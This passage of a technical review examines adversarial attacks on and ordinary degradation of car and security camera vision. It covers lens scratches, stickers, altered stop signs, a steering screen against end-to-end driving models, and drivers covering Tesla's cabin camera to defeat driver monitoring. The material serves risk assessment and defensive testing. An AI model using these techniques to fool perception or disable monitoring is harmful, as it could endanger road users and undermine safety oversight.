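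The slides also describe a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the hours people spend on it. Of the 88 papers in the review, only three gave any cost in money, and none included human effort. In the slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

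In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who worked with AI in industry about what access attackers could get. Between April and July 2023, 271 people filled in the anonymous questionnaire, and 201 of them answered every question. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack.

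Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that systems allow. In eight of the 11 black-box attack papers they compared, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range, but this understates how many systems are exposed, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more. About 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries.

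The survey covers access to models and data, not cameras, so a participant may correctly say that outsiders can't query a model even though anyone can walk up to its camera. The closest match to camera tampering is the 7.4% of participants whose systems accepted outsiders' inputs but didn't reveal the outputs. Someone who scratches the lens of a parked car usually can't see how the network responds either. They would have to design the scratch using another model and risk causing the opposite error to the one they intended.

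Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are self-reported, that their sample leans towards Europe, and that real threat levels may be higher. They also caution that usage changes over time, and their data are now three years old.

More recent papers disagree about what follows from this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients and argues that simple, blind changes are more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. The scratch attack supports this argument, because its designers found damaging marks without computing gradients.

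*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites evidence that phishers are turning to adversarial techniques, which they base on their knowledge of phishing rather than on computer vision methods. The evidence includes more than 9,000 pages that evaded a commercial detector. These appear to be the same pages that Apruzzese and colleagues say the detector was uncertain about. Whether they count as adversarial attacks depends largely on whether the term includes older tricks that happen to work on newer detectors.

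Defences also cost money and reduce accuracy, which strengthens the case for concentrating on likely attackers. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) conclude that attacks have multiplied over a decade of research while defence development has stalled. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks, partly because other design choices could remove the risk.

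### Drivers who block the camera that watches them

The best-documented recent tampering involves drivers who alter cameras in their own cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road, and a cabin camera checks whether they do. Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, reports that drivers used to hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and that some now block the camera. One popular video shows a folded $20 bill hanging over it.

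A press release from US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. NBC also reported that some drivers said they had evaded the driver monitoring by blocking the camera or wearing sunglasses. The videos don't show how many drivers did this, since a driver can fall asleep in front of a working camera. They also don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because they include only what people chose to film and post.

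Krishnamoorthi asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, whether it had tested the monitoring with an obstructed camera or a driver in sunglasses. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* also mentions both methods and says sunglasses defeat the eye-tracking.

These drivers have much better access than the attackers in most research papers. They can reach the camera every day, in private, and see at once whether the car gives a warning, so they can try one object after another without knowing anything about the network. They don't need to hide the change from bystanders and can remove it quickly. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, their input is close to unconstrained.

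Drivers who cover the cabin camera with a banknote want to keep the driver-assistance system running without having to watch the road. This wouldn't work if the car switched the system off whenever it lost sight of the driver. The car may be falsely detecting the banknote's portrait of Andrew Jackson as an attentive driver, as Electrek jokes, or it may simply tolerate a blocked camera. An evaluator could find out which by comparing the banknote with blank paper of the same size. If both work, the problem is how the car responds to a blocked camera, and making the network better at telling portraits from people wouldn't solve it.

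### When breaking the camera is enough

The most common objection to research on lens attacks is that anyone who can touch the lens could paint over it or break it instead. This is the easier-route test applied to cameras, and it is consistent with Apruzzese and colleagues' view that a real attacker will choose the easiest strategy that works.

The comparison can be written as a sum. Suppose an action achieves the goal with probability $p$, and success is worth $V$ to the attacker. The action costs $c$ in money, time and expertise. With probability $r$ the attacker gets caught and pays a penalty, $F$. The expected gain is $pV - c - rF$, so a designed mark, $m$, is a better choice than paint or breakage, $b$, only if

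$$(p_m - p_b)\,V + (r_b - r_m)\,F > c_m - c_b.$$

A designed mark almost always costs more, so it has to be either more likely to achieve the goal or less likely to get the attacker caught. Whether it is depends on the goal:

| Attacker and goal | Likely access | Does blocking the camera achieve the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Motorist who wants a speed camera to stop producing fines | Minutes at the roadside | Yes, until someone cleans or replaces it |
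| Burglar who wants no usable video | Seconds beside a door | Yes, if nobody responds in time |
| Banned visitor who wants face recognition to miss them | Brief, with guards nearby | Yes, if guards still admit people when the camera fails |
| Driver who wants to stop watching the road | Daily and private | Only if the car accepts a blocked cabin camera |
| Impostor who needs to match an authorised face | Brief | No, unless the door opens when the camera fails |
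| Someone who wants a car to misjudge distances | Minutes beside a parked car | No, if the car won't drive with a blocked camera |

The objection is right about the motorist and the burglar. They want the camera to stop working, and a designed mark would take more effort than disabling it and be less effective.

The objection that an attacker could just paint over the camera is weaker where the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. If a lock opens only for a recognised face, painting the camera won't get an impostor through the door. But the impostor could still follow an employee in or wear a good mask. A mark on the lens would also distort everyone else's face, so authorised people might have trouble getting in. A lens attack is therefore realistic only if it is easier than the other ways of getting the same result, even where paint would fail.

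An attacker who wants a car to misjudge distances has a better reason to use a designed mark. Paint on the camera might keep the car parked, while a designed scratch could let it drive and make an error later. But cutting a brake line or throwing something at the windscreen may be easier ways to cause a crash, so the scratch makes sense mainly for someone who wants the crash to look like an accident or a fault in the car.

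Attackers may also prefer a subtle change because it can avoid an alarm. Some cameras can detect that they have been covered, and a faint mark may not trigger the warning. The alarm matters only if someone would respond before the attacker has finished. A burglar who needs two minutes can ignore an alarm that brings a guard in ten, but someone who wants to mislead a camera for weeks has to avoid setting it off.

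Deniability is useful even to an attacker who wants an outage. An employee who sprays paint on a warehouse camera has clearly done something wrong, while one who leaves a greasy smear on it may never have to explain. According to the scratch attack paper, its scratches can pass as wear, but a random smear is just as easy to explain and takes no design work. Deniability is therefore a good reason to test marks that look accidental, but not to assume that someone optimised them. An evaluator could start with ordinary smears and scratches in unlucky positions, then check how much more damage a designed one does. In the scratch experiments, that difference ranged from less than one percentage point to nearly 30.

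How much an attacker gains from long-lasting tampering depends on how specific their goal is. Suppose paint disables a camera but the owner cleans it off after one day, while a scratch causes a serious error on one day in 20 and stays for 200 days. The scratch causes errors on ten days and the paint on one. The scratch suits an attacker who wants to damage a company's reputation and doesn't care when the errors happen, but it is of little use to one who needs an error at a particular time. Each error also gives the owner another chance to discover the scratch.

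### What the lack of recorded attacks can show

The strongest objection to relying on evidence about real attackers is that records show only what attackers have needed to do so far, and only what other people have noticed. If paint and banknotes work, attackers have no reason to develop anything more complicated. They gain a reason when a defender blocks those simple methods.

If there have been $n$ attacks and people recognise each one with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that no record exists is $(1-s)^n$. If tampering is conspicuous and $s$ is 50%, five attacks would go unrecorded only 3% of the time. If a scratch passes as wear and $s$ is 1%, even 100 attacks would leave no record 37% of the time. The empty search of the incident database is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, obvious attacks, but weak evidence about attacks that look like wear.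 We would also expect an empty search if there were no hidden attacks, so it doesn't suggest that they are happening.

The Tesla case shows how attackers adapt when a defence improves. The cabin camera made the steering-wheel weight less useful, so drivers switched to another cheap object, the banknote. If Tesla stops the banknote from working, drivers will probably look for the next cheapest method.

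However, a designed attack could become cheap if one person did the work and many others used the result. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that computing an adversarial example costs criminals less than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature. Software tools can attack many targets remotely, but a lens attack requires someone to reach each camera. This limits attacks on other people's cars far more than tampering by owners, who already have access. Electrek found sellers offering apps and dongles that unlock video playback while a Tesla is moving. If simple covers stopped working, someone could sell a designed sticker in the same way, and the buyer wouldn't need to know how it worked.

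## Testing against dirt, glare and wear in ordinary use

Low sun, fog, dust and scratches from careless cleaning affect outdoor cameras even when nobody attacks them. Safety engineers argue that tests should sample the conditions in which a system will operate, mostly because these ordinary problems are more frequent than attacks. Suppose a car spends 2% of its driving time facing low sun, while one car in 1,000 carries a deliberate, damaging scratch for one month a year. Across all cars, glare would then affect 240 times as many driving hours as the scratch. The scratch would have to cause serious errors 240 times as often per hour to do the same harm.

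This approach replaces the search for the worst change with an average. Let $Q$ describe how often each operating condition $c$ occurs. The evaluator estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\Big[\ell\big(g(c(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $D_c$ is the distribution of scenes that occur under condition $c$. The scenes depend on the condition because weather changes what people do as well as how the picture looks. In fog, drivers slow down and switch on their headlights, so adding artificial fog to photographs from clear days gives an incomplete test.

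### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

A car's camera facing the sun can fail to detect a vehicle ahead even when the camera and its software have no faults. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), international standard ISO 21448, covers hazards like this that arise from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electrical and software faults.

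ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy. When a camera faces low sun, the glare is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the network's inability to track a vehicle through it. The insufficiency is always present, but tests without glare won't reveal it.

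The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Engineers can reproduce known ones on a test track or in simulation. To find unknown ones, they also need long periods of varied driving. If serious errors occur independently, once every $X$ kilometres on average, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-n/X}$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3X$. Engineers who want 95% confidence that serious errors occur less than once per million kilometres must therefore drive about three million kilometres without one.

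The result applies only to the mix of conditions on those drives. If 2% of the three million kilometres were in low sun, the engineers have 60,000 error-free kilometres of glare. By the same calculation, that supports a claim of fewer than one serious error per 20,000 kilometres in glare, which is 50 times weaker. This is a good reason to test difficult conditions more often than they occur in ordinary driving and correct for their frequency afterwards.

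### Where deliberate tampering falls

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could expect. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver activates a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes it harder to recover from an error. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep instead of supervising the car.

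In another of ISO's examples, a camera monitors the driver of a partly automated car. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that stops the camera from noticing, and a condition that makes the car steer wrongly. Sunglasses could stop the camera from noticing. The technology news site Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera-based driver monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes or something covers the camera. This suggests that the banknote trick works by disabling the monitoring, not by passing for a face. Digital Trends also mentions reports of drivers using plastic doll heads, which would have to pass for a face to work.

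The standard probably excludes covering the camera, though it includes falling asleep behind the wheel. ISO's definition of misuse leaves out "deliberate system alterations" and use intended to cause harm. The standard's scope also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO was more direct in the 2019 version, where it classed any intentional alteration to the system's operation as feature abuse. ISO covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities in another standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

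| Event | Likely place in the standards |
|---|---|
| Low sun, fog or ice on a sensor | ISO 21448, as a possible triggering condition |
| Driver uses a motorway function in a city | ISO 21448, as direct misuse |
| Driver falls asleep instead of supervising | ISO 21448, as indirect misuse |
| Driver hangs a banknote over the cabin camera | Outside ISO 21448, as a deliberate alteration |
| Stranger scratches a lens to cause a crash | Outside ISO 21448; under ISO/SAE 21434 if an exposed lens counts as a security vulnerability |

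The last row may leave a gap. If a manufacturer's security team considers only software and networks, it's possible that neither team will examine the scratched lens. A revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and the scope ISO lists for it has the same exclusions.

Ordinary use includes accidental dirt, such as mud from a passing lorry, but not mud that someone deliberately smears on by hand. A test with muddy camera covers provides evidence about both, but the risk estimate for accidental mud is harder to apply to deliberate smearing, because weather and maintenance records can't be used to predict how often people will do it.

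### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of image defects to a standard set of photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established the format with ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, including three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and image compression. Each alteration has five levels of severity, giving 75 altered versions of every photograph. Frost, which imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, is the closest of the 15 to a mark on the glass. Developers are not allowed to train on these 15 corruptions, but they can tune their networks on four others, including one that imitates rain or mud on the lens.

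Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The final score, mean corruption error, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the network targeted in the camera sticker attack, scored 76.7.

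ResNet-50 also misclassified far fewer unaltered photographs than AlexNet, 23.9% compared with 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score from how much corruption raised each network's error rate. By that measure, the two networks were about equally robust. Later networks improved considerably on the main score. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported 33.8 for a much larger network in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*.

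Equal weighting makes the benchmark easy to reproduce, but no real camera encounters all 15 corruptions equally often. Suppose network A has a 30% error rate in fog and 10% on the other 14 types, while network B has 12% on all of them. Network A has the lower plain average, 11.3%. At a harbour where a fifth of the difficult images are foggy and the rest have other corruptions, A's error rate rises to 14% while B's stays at 12%, so B is the better choice. An evaluator can use the published results for each corruption to recalculate the average for a particular site.

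### Current tests for driving and robots

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) adapted the format for cars in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They tested 33 networks that combine images from several cameras into a top-down view of the surroundings. They used eight corruptions, each at three levels of severity: excessive brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour detail, the loss of whole cameras and dropped frames.

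Networks that did well on clean images usually did better on corrupted ones too, but their lead could shrink. On a detection score from 0 to 1, the large version of the BEVFormer network scored 0.52 on clean images, and DETR3D, an older network, scored 0.42. Under corruption, BEVFormer kept about 60% of its score and DETR3D about 71%, giving them nearly equal scores of roughly 0.31 and 0.30. Relying on clean-image scores would greatly exaggerate the benefit of choosing BEVFormer for a car that often drives in bad weather. Both networks date from before 2023, so the figures may not describe current cars.

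None of the eight corruptions represents dirt on the lens, so good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that a system will work with a dirty camera. The same is true of the camera-radar test by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, which uses blur filters.

Robots need different tests because they act on what they see, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of a task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm, varying seven factors in simulation, including lighting, sensor noise and the camera's position. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the networks were especially sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Someone cleaning a workshop could easily knock a camera out of line, so a shifted camera is an ordinary operating condition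 as well as a simple form of tampering.

### Why a better score may not carry over

Developers often improve corruption scores through augmentation, which means editing training images to give the network more varied examples. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether these gains depend on how closely the edits resemble the corruptions in the test.

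They measured resemblance by passing edited images through a trained network and recording how each edit changed the network's internal description of them. This gives every edit a position, $f$, in a space where visually similar edits lie close together. The distance from a set of sampled training edits $A$ to a corruption $c$ is the distance to the nearest edit in the set:

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\bar f(c)\big\|,$$

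where $\bar f(c)$ is the corruption's average position. Mintun and colleagues used the nearest edit because a varied training set may contain only a few blurred images and still teach the network to handle blur. The average position of all its edits could be far from blur and would hide this.

Error was lower when the training edits were closer to the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several augmentation methods that had improved ImageNet-C scores did significantly worse on the new corruptions. A developer can therefore get a good score by training on edits that resemble the test corruptions, without training on the corruptions themselves.

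This weakens the claim that a benchmark of common defects measures general resistance to bad images. It matters less to an engineer who wants a camera to handle fog, if the training fog resembles real fog. But losing accuracy on unfamiliar changes is a serious problem when the tampering is deliberate, because the attacker chooses the change.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen when a car doesn't detect that its cameras' view has degraded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. These crashes and the ones NHTSA later added involved glare, fog and airborne dust, not tampering.

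According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when visibility was too poor and warn the driver. On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash that had happened the previous November, Tesla began developing an update to this software.

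NHTSA counted nine incidents that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. The update would not necessarily have prevented those three, and the estimate implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA said its concerns applied to both the original and updated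 versions of the detection software, and that it would examine six more recent incidents.

The nine incidents don't give a crash rate. NHTSA believes there may have been more, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, requests monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help, but calculating a crash rate in glare also requires the distance driven in glare.

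In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe which conditions reduce the system's ability to see, which of them it recognises, and which it "cannot recognize". For conditions that make the system hand control to the driver, NHTSA asked how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection, the alert and the handover. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

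A manufacturer can list only the blind spots it knows about, but the list would still be useful because an evaluator could test whether it is complete. The letter also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the training, validation and test data. An evaluator could use these counts to check for the problem that Mintun and colleagues found, in which good test results depend on training examples that resemble the test examples.

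NHTSA also asked about false alarms, which are part of the reason poor visibility is hard to detect. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000. A detector that recognises 95% of those minutes and gives a false alert in 1% of the others will produce more than ten false alerts for every correct one, and drivers may start to ignore it. With a higher threshold, the detector would give fewer false alerts but miss more of the dangerous minutes. In its letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed one of its degraded-visibility alerts from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

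Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, but not for the one about conditions the system can't recognise. A timeline that Digital Trends published after a further Tesla crash on 13 October shows no recall or closure of the visibility case.

The investigation strongly supports the safety engineer's priorities. A regulator examined more than three million cars because of problems with ordinary glare and dust, while Apruzzese and colleagues found no recorded incident caused by an adversarial example. The comparison is imperfect because investigators can see glare in a recording more easily than they can tell a deliberate scratch from wear.

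### What an average can miss

Sampling ordinary damage works well for common conditions, but it can miss a rare arrangement that an attacker would look for. Suppose one random scratch in 10,000 shifts a car's distance estimates by 30% because of its angle and position, while the others shift them by 1%. The dangerous scratch raises the average shift only to 1.003%, and an evaluator who tests 1,000 random scratches has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. The gap between random and optimised scratches in He and colleagues' simulations shows that this is a practical concern.

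A test that samples one condition at a time can also miss combinations. The streak from a scratch, for example, appears only when a headlight shines on the lens. ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately. Testing every pair of different corruption types at every combination of severities would require 2,625 altered versions of each photograph instead of 75. Recordings from worn cars at night would include both the scratch and the headlight, so this gap comes from the benchmark's design, not from the decision to sample operating conditions.

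Safety engineers can reply that arrangements found only by searching are too rare to determine the design. If 1% of 3.2 million cars have scratched camera covers, and one scratch in 10,000 is dangerous, about three cars will have a dangerous scratch by chance. Changing the network to protect those cars could make it less accurate in all the others, as retraining on scratches did at night in He and colleagues' simulations.

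This reply is convincing for accidental damage, as long as the consequences aren't extreme. It fails if people make the dangerous scratch on purpose. Someone who scratches 100 cars with a working design creates 100 dangerous cars, however rarely that scratch occurs by chance. The risk then depends on how many people have both the motive and the access, not on how often wear occurs.

Manufacturers can address scratches before settling that question. Replacing worn camera covers at routine inspections would remove both accidental and deliberate scratches without making the network less accurate.

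## Whether a tampered image leads to a system failure

Most tests of altered images measure only the network's output, whether the alteration is a change within a numerical bound, a fitted mark, a likely attack or ordinary weather. They don't show whether a car would run a stop sign, which depends on whether later software corrects the error and whether anyone notices the tampering first.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

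A smear on a car's front camera might make the network miss the vehicle ahead in some frames. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks, draw such cases as graphs that link one error to the next. An error leads to the next only if it meets certain conditions, such as lasting for enough frames and appearing close enough to the car.

The first obstacle is the tracker, which keeps a record of each object and predicts where it should appear next, so it can retain an object that goes undetected for a few frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, in which the tracker starts a record after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. It also tested settings from a research paper that allow 40 misses.

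If the network misses the vehicle in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses the vehicle in any particular six frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the tracker has many chances to fail, and in three seconds of video at 20 frames a second, the chance of six misses in a row at some point is about 70%. A run of 40 misses would almost never happen.

A mark on the lens covers the same part of every frame, so the misses it causes are not independent. The network may miss the vehicle for as long as its image stays behind the mark, then detect it reliably once it moves clear. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than the average miss rate suggests. A tracker also gives little protection against a steady error in distance, because smoothing removes random jitter but leaves a constant bias.

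Changing an object's label can also break its track. In recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, leaving a record too short for the next program to predict the vehicle's motion. The researchers inserted the wrong label themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of such an error but not whether a lens mark could cause it.

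Errors that get past the tracker may still have no effect on planning. Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and doesn't predict the motion of objects moving too slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that these steps would defeat one published attack, which relies on small errors in a parked car's position. A missed traffic sign matters only in certain situations, while a missed vehicle directly ahead can easily cause a crash.

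Whether an error in distance causes a crash depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres from 30 mph and 20.4 metres from 35 mph. In the drive-up tests of the scratch attack, the largest relative shift in the network's distance estimate was between 20 metres through a clean cover and about 26 through a scratched one.

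Suppose a car with that error approaches a stationary vehicle at 35 mph and brakes at the last possible moment. It would start braking when it estimated the distance at 20.4 metres, but the actual distance would be only 15.7 metres, and it would hit the vehicle at about 17 mph. At 30 mph, the car wouldn't need to brake until it was 15 metres away. The scratch had much less effect at shorter distances than that, so the car would probably start braking nearly on time. Real cars usually brake earlier and more gently, which gives them time to correct the estimate.

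### Tests in simulated and commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a simulated car run the sign. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often several detectors recognised them in each range of distances. They then fed those detection rates into a simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. Yet at 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car run the sign in any case where it stopped for an unaltered one.

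The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector couldn't recognise an unaltered sign either. In the four nearest ranges, the attack raised the average miss rate only from 24% to 35%. Another attack failed because the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, which was early enough to stop from 30 mph.

Misreading a sign can still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car had to decide whether to brake, the share of runs in which it ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Gentler braking also helped one of the original attacks. With Apollo's tracker settings at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, but in none when it braked at 6. At the gentler rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and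 the attack hid the sign much better at that distance than at 20 metres. In a separate test, a pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, without any redesign.

Commercial cars have also given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled the perception system of one commercial car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested altered stop signs and speed limit signs on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the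 original papers, which had tested the attacks on recognition models other than the ones they were designed for.

Three of the four cars remembered signs. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The cars with a memory still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. An attack that makes the car see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the chance of success at moment $i$ is $s_i$ and the moments are independent, the overall chances are

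$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i).$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the car at each of five moments, it hides a sign 3% of the time, because it must succeed at all five, and creates a false one 97% of the time, because one success is enough. A mark on the lens would also be less likely to hide a sign than to create a false one. As a car approaches a roadside sign, the sign's image moves towards the edge of the frame, so a small mark would cover it for only part of the approach, and one clear view could be enough for the car to remember the sign.

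But memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without it resisted all six attacks tried against it, and the only car fooled by any attack did remember signs. The cars also had unusually long to recognise each sign, because the researchers drove at 5 mph for safety. The 50-metre approach takes 22 seconds at that speed, but less than four at 30 mph. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three times in one case out of eight.

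Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, without a separate tracker to filter out errors. Zhang and colleagues left such systems out of their analysis. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked these systems with a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead. A rear-facing camera recorded how the victim responded, and software changed the picture to correct the victim's course. In simulation, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. A fixed mark on a lens can't make such corrections, so this result is weak evidence of what a sticker or scratch could do.

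The studies that followed errors furthest into driving did not alter the camera, and those that altered the camera did not test driving:

| Study | What the researchers altered | Last stage they tested |
|---|---|---|
| *The Translucent Patch*, Tesla test | A real camera, with a coloured sheet | The car's display |
| *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* | Real camera covers, with scratches | The networks' output |
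| Zhou and colleagues, camera and radar | Stored images and radar data | The networks' output |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | Printed stop signs and a T-shirt | Simulated driving |
| Wang and colleagues, commercial cars | Printed road signs | The cars' displays |
| Sun and colleagues | A screen on another vehicle | Driving in simulation and with a small model car |

An evaluator could close this gap with Wang and colleagues' simulation method by filming the approach to a vehicle or sign through a marked cover, measuring the errors at each distance and feeding them into the simulated car. The evaluator should replay the errors in their original order, because drawing them at random for each frame would break up the long runs of misses that a lens mark can cause.

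### Why a second sensor may not help

Many cars combine cameras with radar or laser rangefinders, so a tampered camera may not be the car's only source of information. Researchers rarely test attacks against these combinations. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only four had results for combined sensors.

In their camera-radar test, Zhou and colleagues altered data from only one sensor at a time. The table shows the strongest version of each of four changes, for one network that detects objects (CRN) and one that estimates depth (Cam&mmWave).

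| Change | Effect on CRN's detection score | Effect on Cam&mmWave's average depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lens in front of the camera | −23% | 3.8 times as large |
| Heavy Gaussian blur of the camera image | −25% | 5.2 times as large |
| 70% of radar points removed | −3% | 1.03 times as large |
| 200% error in radar distances | −8% | 1.13 times as large |

Radar did not compensate for bad images. The networks take most of their information from the camera, and some use radar points only to refine detections already made from the camera image. This also explains why damaging the radar data had little effect.

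The 25% drop in CRN's score may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images and each car had six cameras. Under nearly every kind of severe blur, CRN's score fell to about 0.35 and stayed there as the blur increased. This would happen if the network had become almost useless in the front view but still worked normally in the others. An evaluator should therefore report the score for the altered camera separately.

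These are research networks tested on stored data, so the results don't show whether a production car would brake. A manufacturer could also combine the sensors differently. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges the sensors' data before detection, from late fusion, which detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the results. With late fusion, radar could still detect a vehicle that the camera missed.

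The matching rule determines how much the second sensor helps. Suppose a smear makes the camera miss half of all vehicles, and radar independently misses 10%. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, it misses 5% of vehicles. If it requires both to report it, it misses 55%, which is worse than using the camera alone. But the first rule also accepts every false object from either sensor, so the car may brake for nothing.

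A second camera may not help either if the software relies on the damaged view, as happened in the scratch study's test with a stereo camera.

### How software detects a covered, blurred or moved camera

Even when other sensors can't correct the error, the system may notice that something is wrong with the camera. Mantini and Shah (2023), in *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*, reviewed methods for security cameras. Most look for a covered lens, a blurred picture or a camera that has moved, and most compare the current image $I_t$ with reference images $I_r$ from normal operation:

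$$R = D\big(T(I_t),\, F(I_r)\big).$$

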